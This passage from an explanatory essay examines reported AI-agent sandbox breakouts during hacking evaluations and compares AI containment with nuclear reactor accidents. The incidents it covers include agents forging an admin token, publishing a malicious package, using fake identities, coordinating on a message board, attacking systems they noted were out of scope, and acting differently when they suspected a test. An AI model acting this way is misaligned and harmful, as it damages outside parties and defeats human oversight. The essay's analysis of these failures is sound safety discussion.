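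Irregular has an obvious interest in playing down the affair, but it is right that the three developers' disclosures do not count as three independent breaches, which would be stronger evidence. The disclosures do suggest that the behaviour is not unique to one company's training, because models from all three got out through the same gap. The shared web domain also cannot explain the PyPI package or the search through 9,000 targets.

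### The British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, but expected them to attack only a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one hacking exercise with seven models between 25 and 28 July. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

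The worst sequence was the attempt to use fake identities to get malicious code into an open-source project. An agent also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding assistants, to run harmful code. In a case similar to the message board at OpenAI, one agent left public offers of help for other agents working on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had set up. Agents from different companies also cooperated, since OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used an access key that another developer's agent had left in public.

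AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI responded much faster than OpenAI did, but the agents had already been active for up to three days, and the monitoring that caught them was not designed to watch evaluations. AISI found no resulting harm. It gives much of the credit to people, including the maintainer who refused the code and a member of the public who became suspicious and opened it only in a secure environment. It also says the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow.

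Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The exact rates mean little with so few runs, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance. The overall rate of one run in 12 is roughly 2,000 times the rate in Anthropic's first review. The British agents had open internet access and a very hard exercise, so the difference mostly reflects the setting.

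A blocked task is the most common feature of these incidents. At OpenAI the targets were impossible, and in at least two of Anthropic's cases Claude could not reach the fictional target it was supposed to attack. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly suggested to the agent that no permitted solution existed. Blocked tasks can't be the whole explanation, because AISI saw the same behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly.

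### Incidents outside hacking tests

A case in Australia suggests that agents sometimes attack real systems even when nobody has asked them to practise hacking. The AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* entry, dated 18 June, concerns an OpenAI agent that was researching public spending on medicine. The agent reportedly got past repeated access blocks and entered non-public parts of a statistics service run for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's announcement on 24 September that the agent had accessed both public and non-public files.

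OpenAI and the Australian government still disagree about how serious this was. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), OpenAI says the agent saw aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, called it a hack and said the agent had also written files to an internal server, though investigators had not yet confirmed the claim about the files. Both sides say there is no evidence that the agent opened any patient's records. The portal provides statistics to the public, so the damage may have been slight. It is harder to excuse that the government didn't hear about it for nearly three months, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes further delays in Canberra.

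A smaller case arose in everyday use. The Australian Signals Directorate, which advises the public on computer security, describes how a user's AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed (ASD, 2026). The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The harm was minor, but it fell on someone else, and the user had not approved the action.

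### What the test rates show

Anthropic has since tested its models for this kind of behaviour in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, about twelve times the rate of Opus 5.5 (3.3%) and Mythos 5.2 (3.1%). The difference between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 is too small to interpret without knowing the number of scenarios.

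Anthropic built a replica of the PyPI incident and found a gap in the same direction. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Together with the British figures, this is good evidence that Mythos 5 was unusually reckless. The newer Mythos models also broke out less often, which is evidence against the idea that models inevitably break out more as they become more capable. Anthropic attributes at least part of the improvement in biased reasoning to changes in training.

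A low rate in a test is weaker evidence about what a model will do elsewhere if the model suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic accepts that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In the replica, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The test could not measure whether they would check as carefully on the real internet.

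Tests also cover only the situations somebody has thought of. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 would behave, because the company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

Even an accurate breach rate for a single agent can mislead when thousands of agents run at once. If the 3.1% rate held across 10,000 runs with the same opportunity, there would be about 310 breaches. That estimate assumes agents act independently, but the agents at OpenAI did not. One agent's request for help started the main message board, and nearly every agent on the board joined the attack once it began, which a test of one agent in one sandbox would not have predicted.

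### The incidents compared

None of these events went higher on the ladder than a break-in.

| System | Setting | Cause of breach | Who noticed | Damage | Step on the ladder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI hacking evaluation, July | Agents exploited an unknown flaw in the package store | Hugging Face | Code run on 41 workers; credentials, internal data and four private repositories taken | Break-in |
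| OpenAI research models | OpenAI evaluations, 19 July | Agents exploited software flaws and used keys left by earlier agents | OpenAI's monitoring | Part of OpenAI's research network taken over and later rebuilt | Breakout |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Irregular's test, January | Internet access left on by mistake | Anthropic, in August | Unauthorised access to outside systems | Break-in |
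| Claude Opus 4.7 | Irregular's test, four runs | Internet access left on by mistake | Anthropic, in July | Credentials and several hundred rows of live data exposed | Break-in |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Irregular's test | Internet access left on by mistake | PyPI's security systems removed the package; Anthropic found the cause | Malicious package run on 15 systems; a security company's database accessed | Break-in |
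| Anthropic research model | Irregular's test | Internet access left on by mistake | Anthropic, in July | One company's application compromised | Break-in |
| OpenAI model | Irregular's test | Internet access left on by mistake | Irregular | One website exploited | Break-in |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Irregular's test | Internet access left on by mistake | Irregular | Changes to one company's internal systems, according to press reports | Break-in |
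| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI hacking exercise, July | None; AISI had allowed internet access | AISI's security team | No harm found | Attempted break-in |
| OpenAI agent | Research on Australian health spending, June | Agent reportedly got past access blocks | OpenAI told the government | Non-public files accessed; writing of files in dispute | Break-in |

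## Did the systems break out, or were they let out?

In most of these cases, people made a mistake before any agent did something it should not have. Irregular left internet access on, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after finding that agents had taken over its package store. Many critics think these mistakes show that the companies let the agents out, rather than that the agents escaped.

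### The case for negligence

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, the legal scholar Kate Klonick (2026) wrote that OpenAI's models "escaped because someone left the door open". She accuses the company of disabling its own safeguards, misconfiguring its containment and exposing an outsider to harm while nobody independent was watching. She thinks the evidence points to ordinary firms that cut corners.

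Several security practitioners agreed. Klonick quotes Dan Guido, of the security company Trail of Bits, who saw a failure of containment "with the safeties turned off". Jake Williams, another practitioner, said that describing a model as escaped can amount to admitting that the sandbox was built wrong. Bitdefender, which sells security software, also held OpenAI responsible for failing to isolate its testing system.

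Heidy Khlaaf, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, is more specific about what the company should have done. She is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry. The institute quotes her as saying that basic engineering practices "could have perfectly prevented this incident". She told Booth that a sandbox connected to a package service is not truly sealed. Engineers in nuclear plants, where she used to audit systems, often use an air gap, meaning they physically cut a system off from the internet. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, suggested the same remedy in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, though he said he did not know the details of OpenAI's setup.

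Khlaaf is probably right that an air gap would have stopped this attack. OpenAI could have preloaded the packages onto a store with no outside connection, so that a flaw in the store would not have given the agents a way onto the internet. OpenAI says it was balancing security against usefulness, because some of its research needed packages or web browsing. That is a reason to connect some agents, but a poor reason to connect agents that had been told to hack and had no filters to restrain them.

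OpenAI's technical report came out four weeks after Klonick's essay and mostly strengthens her case. Many research runs shared a single credential for the package store, and agents had already reached the internet through the store in May. In early July, OpenAI discovered that agents had also taken over the store. It blocked the paths it knew to be vulnerable but left the store connected to the internet. The day after testing resumed, agents got onto the internet through a different flaw in the store. OpenAI did not know about that flaw, but it had good reason to know that the store was a weak point.

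Switching off the filters is harder to condemn, because a test of what a model can do has to let the model do it. It was "a human decision", as Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, stressed in a remark that Governance Intelligence repeats, but Saxe called this kind of testing "totally normal". Anthropic also tests without its usual safeguards and says this is safe only if the containment is adequate. OpenAI's mistake was to remove one protection while relying on another that had already failed.

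### The charge of hype

Klonick also objects to how OpenAI told the story. "The apology doubles as an advertisement," she writes, because it presents a failure of control as proof of a remarkable product. In its first statement, OpenAI described models "going to extreme lengths" and using substantial computing power to find a way out. It also brought Hugging Face into a programme that gives defenders access to its models, which Klonick compares to a sales funnel. She uses the historian Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's boasts and so helps to sell a product by warning of its dangers. She worries that lawmakers who believe the story will write rules for unstoppable machines, such as a compulsory off switch, and neglect duller measures such as independent audits of testing.

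She does not claim that OpenAI staged the attack, but others have suggested it. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, criticises a robotics professor in Stockholm for saying the affair might be a publicity stunt. This theory is unlikely. Hugging Face found the intrusion and went to the police before OpenAI said anything, and outside investigators later read the agents' records. The affair has also hurt OpenAI, which in late August was still pausing some of its work and had delayed its next model, Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

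Casey Newton, in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, points out another cost. OpenAI's safety policy commits it to halt development if a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, until it has suitable safeguards. Newton thinks the attack seems to meet that description. One package store and one victim fall short of "many", but a company looking for publicity would hardly want to raise the question. (Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor.)

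Klonick's milder charge, that OpenAI described its own failure in flattering terms, is right. That is a reason to distrust the company's adjectives, but not the technical facts, which Hugging Face and the investigators could compare with their own records.

### Did anything go "rogue"?

Much of the argument has been about the word "rogue". Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the agent had not gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Deven Desai, who teaches technology law and ethics at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in Mapping Ignorance's *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026) that only humans go rogue. He says it is no surprise that software tries every option when nobody specifies what it may not do, and that computer scientists have known this for decades.

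These critics fear that talk of rebellion lets companies avoid responsibility. Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who says that describing AI systems as people makes them even harder to control. Ahmed connects this with "accountability laundering", the AI researcher Kate Crawford's term for a shell game in which designers, deployers and users can each blame somebody else. Gizmodo quotes the economist Christian Catalini, who would rather people looked at the race between laboratories, where the strongest incentive discourages anything that slows the work, including security.

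The writer Eryk Salvaggio goes further in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* and objects to attributing any mind to the systems. He notes that 93% of the exercises the agents discussed came from a set that no model had ever solved, so the trouble started with the tasks. He also warns against picturing 1,200 agents as 1,200 individuals, since nearly all of them were copies of one model. This correction is useful because 700 copies of a model can repeat one bad decision 700 times, whereas 700 people who join a crime have each decided separately. Salvaggio calls the agents a "stochastic flock", after the description of language models as "stochastic parrots" that recombine patterns from their training text.

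The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, describes an agent as a fairly simple program running in a loop. It sends a model a description of the situation, carries out the action the model suggests, adds the result to the description and repeats. After thousands of rounds, he argues, the system is likely to be pursuing a garbled version of what anybody wanted. He also distrusts the reasoning that models write before they act, because studies have found that it can be a plausible story unrelated to how the model reached its answer. Models are also trained on a great deal of science fiction, and they tend to write in that style when a prompt mentions that they are AI systems. Newport says that using selected passages to suggest a sentient conspirator "borders on research malpractice".

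Newport's essay first explained the swarm as a standard technique in which a program hands parts of its task to helper programs. On 1 September he added a correction, because the METR report had shown hundreds of separate programs that were supposed to be working alone. The correction weakens an important part of his account, because nobody had set up this group or given it a plan. Still, the cooperation was not a complete surprise, since OpenAI had trained its research model to collaborate.

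### What the records show

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the model went "rogue" in the sense that it behaved far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not in the sense that it had developed malicious goals of its own. He also rejects the idea that it simply did as it was told, since hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task.

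The agents' instructions support him. Wijk and colleagues report that each agent was instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In a small sample of between 10 and 30 transcripts, the investigators found no agent that concluded that breaking into Hugging Face was part of the exercise. A separate search of all the roughly 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

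Seth's remark that the agents did "exactly what human beings told them to do" was about Anthropic's cases, and it fits them better. According to Anthropic, the prompt set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden data and wrongly said there was no internet access. But the remark is only partly true even of these cases. In all four runs against the company with the matching web address, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually wrote that the systems were real and kept attacking. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, though nobody had told it so.

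Anthropic's later experiments with Mythos 5 support Newport's doubts about written reasoning, because stronger evidence that the internet was real changed the model's writing much more than its actions. But at OpenAI the written reasoning sometimes predicted actions well. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that found working email credentials and considered using them to ask the owner of a private dataset for access. It posted on the message board to ask for consent or a veto. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security, and the first agent dropped the idea.

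People can use such evidence without believing that machines have minds. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, as people do when they say that a chess program wants to protect its queen. A reader who commented on Newport's essay applied this to the attack, arguing that the agents would probably not have done many of the things they did if they had not "believed" that the scorer would check how they got their answers. OpenAI could test that prediction by telling agents how the scorer works and running the exercises again. Newport's explanation, that the agents had a garbled goal, predicts much less and fits poorly with agents that pursued one technical aim for days.

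Haggstrom accepts nearly all the facts the sceptics cite but finds the phrase "didn't go rogue" misleading, because it implies there is no need to worry. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips causes a catastrophe by following that order relentlessly, and it too never acquires a goal of its own.

### Would an ordinary program have got out?

One way to get past the argument over wording is to imagine the same sandbox, with the same fault, running an ordinary program that only carries out steps a programmer wrote in advance. The program might download some packages, scan a list of addresses and try common passwords. If it would also have got out, the breach is evidence only about the sandbox, but if not, something about the agent helped to cause the breach.

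OpenAI reports that on 9 July an agent that had already taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to reach the internet, and the company's network controls blocked the connection. An ordinary script would have received an error message, perhaps tried again, and stopped. The agent found parts of the package store that it could exploit and reached the internet through them. No programmer could have written that step in advance, because nobody knew about the flaw.

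An agent found such a flaw when it took over the store in June. The agent sent the store a genuine request to renew its access, along with a forged administrator's pass that had an invalid signature. The store should have rejected the pass, but it issued a new one with a valid signature and full administrator rights. Ordinary software doesn't test whether a forged pass will work unless somebody has told it to.

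An ordinary program would also have got out of Irregular's tests, because the network let traffic through and the fictional company's name led to a real website. A vulnerability scanner, a type of tool that has existed for decades, would have contacted the same site if given that name. It might also have broken into the site, since Anthropic says that Claude relied on basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic says that OpenAI's models, by contrast, exploited a novel vulnerability, while Claude used "an open path". Klonick's sentence about the door therefore describes Anthropic's incidents better than OpenAI's, although she published it the day before Anthropic disclosed them.

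A system can be let out at one step of an incident and break out at another. When Mythos 5 put its malicious package on PyPI, any program could have got out through the open network. But the model had first found that a set of installation instructions named a package that didn't exist, and inferred that anyone who published one under that name could get it installed. It then got past the obstacles to registering an account. A script would have stopped at the first registration form unless its author had foreseen the whole sequence.

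Whether the agents did something new depends on which ordinary program we compare them with. Searching for flaws is not new. Since the late 1980s, programmers have used fuzzers, which feed software large amounts of random input, to find unknown flaws. But a fuzzer tests the program somebody has pointed it at and reports any crash to that person. It doesn't choose a different program to attack when a connection is refused. A skilled human hacker in the same sandbox might well have done that, so this comparison can distinguish AI agents from earlier software but not from people.

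Ordinary carelessness also contributed a lot to the agents' success. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* calls human error the attacker's biggest advantage, because a single stolen credential opened several systems. Most of the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face failed, and the article borrows a comparison with a bear that tries every cooler on a campsite and needs only one to open.

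The sceptics would instead keep the same agent and replace the sandbox with a sound one. The agent would very likely have stayed inside then too, if the sandbox had been air-gapped. So the breach at OpenAI required both a faulty sandbox and a capable agent. People who name only one of them as the cause usually name the one they want fixed.

### Blame, intention and search

The debate mixes up who is to blame, whether the system has intentions, and whether it probes its containment for gaps. People often treat an answer to one question as an answer to the others.

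Blame doesn't depend on what kind of thing escaped. The software engineer Sean Goedecke replies to Salvaggio by imagining that overenthusiastic interns at OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face. Nobody would need to prove that the interns lacked minds before holding the company responsible. But holding the company responsible doesn't settle whether the hazard is new. X-rays injured people in a way that nothing had before, even though better shielding might have saved Clarence Dally.

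We may not know for a long time whether the systems intended to break out, and defenders can't wait for the answer. Newton writes in Platformer that a company under attack by an autonomous system probably won't care at that moment whether the system is sentient. Intention would matter a great deal in judging the agents morally, but a server receives the same traffic whether or not the agents intended the attack.

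Search is different because it affects how the harm comes about, which is the subject of the mechanism test. A passive hazard gets out through a gap that happens to lie in its path. A system that searches can also find gaps that nobody knew about, and it keeps trying after a barrier has stopped it once. People can check this claim about behaviour in the logs without deciding whether the system has a mind. Salvaggio, who denies that it has one, accepts the claim. He writes in Cybernetic Forests that anyone who trains a model to look for exploits "should expect it to find them". He is rightly criticising OpenAI for failing to prepare, but he is also describing a hazard that looks for its own way out.

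Negligence and a new hazard can therefore both be present, and several people on each side say so. Klonick grants that an agent breaching containment and attacking an outsider is what safety researchers had warned about for years. Hobbhahn told Booth that the attack was a "wake-up call" about losing control of powerful AI, but he still holds the company responsible for containment, telling Scientific American, "You have to be able to contain it."

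People still disagree about how far care can prevent breakouts. An OpenAI employee who spoke to Booth anonymously said that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that the company always tried to patch the holes, but that it was "impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". Fortune (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that people had long expected such an event and that the best scientists still don't know how to prevent it. The researchers in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also doubt that better security controls alone will be enough as agents become more capable.

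The employee has an obvious interest in calling the problem impossible, and Khlaaf has a good reply: disconnect the sandbox from the internet instead of patching it. In July, that would have been less trouble than what followed. But it works only where an agent can do its job without a connection. The OpenAI agent that got into the Australian statistics service needed the web for its research on public spending.

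## How does an AI escape compare with a nuclear accident?

Khlaaf's air gap comes from the nuclear industry, which has spent eighty years containing a hazard that can grow faster than anyone can react. People often compare AI with nuclear technology, but they may mean the bomb, the reactor or the treaties. The reactor is the closest match for an AI escape because its operators try to prevent a runaway reaction, which a bomb's makers want.

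### A chain reaction and its clock

When a nucleus of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, it usually splits and releases two or three more. Some of these neutrons leak out of the fuel or end up in other materials, and others split more nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If k is exactly 1, the reactor runs at steady power. Below 1 the reaction dies away, and above 1 it grows by itself.

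The speed of a chain reaction also depends on the generation time, the average time between one fission and the next. After t seconds, a reaction with a generation time of l seconds has grown by a factor of about e^((k − 1)t/l), where e is roughly 2.718 and k is the size of each generation relative to the last. Suppose k is 1.001, so that each generation is a tenth of a per cent larger than the one before. A neutron that emerges at the moment of fission causes the next fission after about 0.0001 seconds, which allows 10,000 generations in a second and makes the exponent 10. *Nuclear Reactor Theory IV*, a set of lecture notes from Brigham Young University, gives the result as 22,027-fold growth in one second, which is too fast for anyone to push in a control rod.

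Reactors are controllable because a few of the neutrons are delayed. About 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 come from radioactive fragments of the split nuclei, which release them after 12.8 seconds on average. These delayed neutrons raise the average generation time to about 0.083 seconds (0.65% of 12.8 seconds), more than 800 times what it would be without them. Only about 12 generations then fit into a second, so at the same k the power rises by 1.2% per second.

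Physicists knew about delayed neutrons before they had a reactor. Henry DeWolf Smyth's official history of the American bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, describes an experiment in which they switched off a cyclotron and counted the neutrons that kept arriving. About 1% were at least a hundredth of a second late. Smyth explains that if the multiplication factor k is only 1.01 with every control removed, and a single rod changes it by 0.002, there are enough delayed neutrons "to allow easy control". When Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, its power doubled about every two minutes. One physicist stood by with an axe to cut the rope that held up an emergency rod.

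The margin is narrow. If k exceeds 1 by more than the share of delayed neutrons, the reaction can grow without them, which engineers call prompt critical. In an example from International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) training material, k is 1.012 and the generation time is 0.00006 seconds. The calculated power grows sevenfold in a hundredth of a second and nearly 500 million-fold in a tenth, though a real power reactor would destroy itself long before that.

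### What leaves time with AI?

Nothing in an AI system corresponds to the late neutrons, although the growth in July was slow by a reactor's standards. Between the first night and the end of 13 July, the number of agents that had used OpenAI's message board rose from about 50 to about 1,200, doubling roughly once a day, whereas the reaction Fermi controlled doubled every two minutes. The agents were not reproducing. OpenAI had already launched them, so the number using the board could not exceed the number launched. OpenAI had eight days between the agents' entry into Hugging Face's systems and the alarm that led to the shutdown.

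Fermi's team, however, watched neutron counters throughout the experiment, and a modern reactor shuts itself down if the count rises too fast. Nobody at OpenAI was counting the agents on the board. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, an OpenAI vice-president, who called it troubling that an "ecology" of agents had operated "undetected for weeks". His description slightly understates OpenAI's fault, because the company's monitoring tool had raised an alarm on 27 June.

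Several ordinary obstacles gave OpenAI what time it had. The agents needed hours or days to find each flaw, and they could run only on OpenAI's machines. If they had tried to copy the weights, the transfer would have taken hours more. These delays depend on current engineering, and AI companies work to shorten some of them because customers prefer faster agents. In a reactor, by contrast, the latest delayed neutrons come mainly from bromine-87, which has a half-life of about 55 seconds that engineers cannot shorten.

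People can add delays, for example by making an agent wait for approval. They can also install automatic cut-offs that act faster than a person. But a company under pressure can remove these delays, and a capable agent may find a way round them.

### The building around the reactor

Control rods keep the reaction steady, and containment is there in case control fails. The fuel consists of ceramic pellets inside zirconium tubes, which stand in a steel pressure vessel. A gas-tight containment building surrounds the vessel. It keeps radioactive material inside during an accident but doesn't stop the accident itself.

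The best evidence that such a building works comes from Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the accident began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when pumps supplying water to the steam generators failed. The reactor shut down automatically, which ended the chain reaction before the serious part of the accident began. But the radioactive fragments in the fuel kept producing heat, which water had to carry away. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, while instruments in the control room indicated that it had closed.

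No instrument showed how much water covered the core. As the NRC explains, the staff judged this from the water level in another tank, the pressurizer. That level seemed high enough, so they cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted.

The containment building stayed intact and held almost all of the radioactive material. About two million people nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. Pipes connected the reactor's cooling system to an auxiliary building next door, and much of the material that escaped came through there. A reactor needs pipes through its containment wall to be useful, and OpenAI's package store served a similar purpose. After the accident, the NRC tightened its requirements for closing off the containment building.

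Chernobyl was a different kind of accident. On 26 April 1986, operators in Soviet Ukraine were running a low-power test on a Soviet-designed RBMK reactor. An American reactor's chain reaction stops if the cooling water is lost, but an RBMK's could speed up. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) reports that, in a core that had been in service for some time, losing all the water could add reactivity equal to four to five times the delayed-neutron share. That is far beyond the point at which delayed neutrons can keep the reaction slow enough to control.

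The emergency rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in, and their graphite sections could at first increase the reaction in the lower part of the core. The computer that calculated the safety margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to update.

According to the American Nuclear Society's *Chernobyl Remembered*, the power of the Chernobyl reactor rose to an estimated 100 times its normal level, and a steam explosion blew the roof off. Training notes on nuceng.ca (2004) attribute the surge to prompt neutrons. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant Accident*, radiation killed 28 workers within four months, and two more died of other causes within hours of the explosion. The authorities evacuated about 115,000 people in 1986 and 220,000 later. Doctors have found thyroid cancer in about 6,000 people who were children or adolescents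 in the area at the time, and 15 of them had died by 2005.

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *The RBMK* names the lack of a massive steel and concrete containment as the most significant difference between Chernobyl's reactor design and most other plants, and cites Three Mile Island as proof that American containment buildings work. The building at Three Mile Island did work, but the reactor inside it had already shut down, whereas Chernobyl's blew apart in a runaway reaction. An American containment building might not have held that explosion. Similarly, a sandbox that has held weaker models may not hold a stronger one.

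### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

Engineers could improve containment after some accidents because those accidents were survivable. In the summer of 1942, physicists meeting in Berkeley, California, had to consider an accident that no one would survive. Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion released enough heat to ignite the surrounding air, the fire could spread through the whole atmosphere.

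This was another question about multiplication, because the fire could spread only if each burning region heated at least as much fresh air to the point of fusion. Hans Bethe calculated that it would not, because such hot gas radiates energy away faster than fusion can replace it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a Los Alamos report in 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They made pessimistic assumptions about the reaction rates, which nobody had measured well, and still found that the energy losses exceeded the gains at any temperature. But they called for further work, because the argument was complex and the experimental evidence was poor.

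Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been higher than about three in a million. Bethe maintained that there had never been any chance, because the fire was physically impossible.

Bethe was right, but similar experts made a serious mistake a few years later. In 1954 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons, not the expected six, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. When a calculation puts the chance of disaster at three in a million, the chance that the calculation contains a mistake is probably much larger.

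In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that a very powerful AI would escape human control. This is much harder than Hans Bethe's problem of whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The physics of nitrogen is the same everywhere, so a worst-case reaction rate sets a limit on what any bomb could do to the air. Nobody knows a comparable limit for a future AI model, whose behaviour also depends on how people train and confine it. An estimate for AI would be closer to a forecast than a calculation, but companies would have to state their assumptions to make one.

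### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a bleaker lesson from Three Mile Island than the regulators did. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have serious accidents however well people run them. By complexity he meant that parts interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot follow at the time. Tight coupling means that one step leads quickly to the next, leaving no time to stop and think.

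Perrow thought a nuclear plant was both complex and tightly coupled. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a muddle over timetables can last for weeks without hurting anyone. A dam is tightly coupled but simple enough for engineers to see what is going wrong. Adding safety devices to a nuclear plant, such as the valve that stuck at Three Mile Island, may not help, because each is another part that can interact with the rest.

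The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, applies Perrow's theory to the attack on Hugging Face. It agrees with him that such accidents are bound to happen, but disagrees with his suggestion that society might have to redesign or abandon some technologies. It argues that society can decide to accept the harm from accidents, and that "we should treat them as a gift" when people can work out what happened.

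The attack was complex. Nobody had foreseen that a package store could be used as a message board, and staff who saw separate pieces of the attack did not understand what they were seeing. Some parts were also tightly coupled, because one credential could open several systems.

But the kind of coupling that matters most to Perrow was loose. OpenAI could stop a test run at any moment with little disruption, and it had days to do so. A reactor keeps heating after shutdown, as happened at Three Mile Island, but a stopped agent does nothing more. The attack therefore met one of Perrow's conditions and only part of the other. Whether AI meets both depends on where people use it, because switching off an agent that ran a power grid or a hospital's drug supply could itself do harm.

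Three Mile Island may not have met Perrow's conditions either. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins has argued that the accident was a management failure. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also misread the situation, but the warning never reached the staff at Three Mile Island. The warnings OpenAI missed in May and June fit Hopkins's account better than Perrow's.

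Even if Perrow was right about both cases, his theory would put AI in an existing class of danger. He developed it for nuclear and chemical plants, whose components did not search for ways to escape containment.

### What researchers take from the comparison

Most research that compares AI with nuclear technology is not about accidents. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them by the problem they address.

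| Problem | Nuclear precedent | Examples of lessons for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early years of a technology | Secrecy in the wartime bomb project; the failed Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control | Secrets leak, so safety work cannot wait until the last moment; rivals will reject a plan that locks in one country's lead |
| International security | The arms race and deterrence | Threats against AI infrastructure might deter a bid for dominance; closely matched competitors are especially dangerous |
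| Treaties and institutions | The IAEA and arms-control inspections | Inspectors could check advanced chips more easily than software |
| Safety rules within a country | Regulation of nuclear plants | Developers should have to show that risks stay below a set threshold |

The last group is the closest to breakouts, and Hatz calls it relatively new. It is also the most optimistic, because its contributors think regulators can adapt rules that have worked elsewhere.

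Critics of the analogy stress that AI has thousands of uses and a nuclear weapon has only one. Software is also harder to detect than uranium, and private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled the early nuclear programmes. AI changes faster than institutions can respond, and governments disagree about its dangers, while the bombing of Hiroshima left little doubt about the bomb's. On escape specifically, Hatz reports that releasing a trained model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. Whoever obtains the weights has the finished model, while a country that obtains a bomb design still needs uranium.

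Her central finding is that an analogy can be useful even when the two cases are not closely similar. Nuclear history gives researchers a vocabulary for strategic problems, and ambitious proposals for AI are easier to raise because governments once discussed international control of atomic energy. Nuclear history also provides warnings. If a policy worked for uranium but would fail for software, it is useful to learn why.

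This is a good defence of the analogy as a source of ideas. But if differences don't count against an analogy, its usefulness can't show that two hazards are of the same kind. Hatz's sample also favours her conclusion, because she selected works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. People who had considered the comparison and found it useless were unlikely to be among the 43.

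### Learning from each other's accidents

In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026), Bhardwaj calls the largest AI firms hostages of one another. If one releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, others may take it as permission to do the same. He considers government regulation essential, but he also wants the companies to regulate themselves, as the nuclear industry did, before they lose their credibility and face legal consequences.

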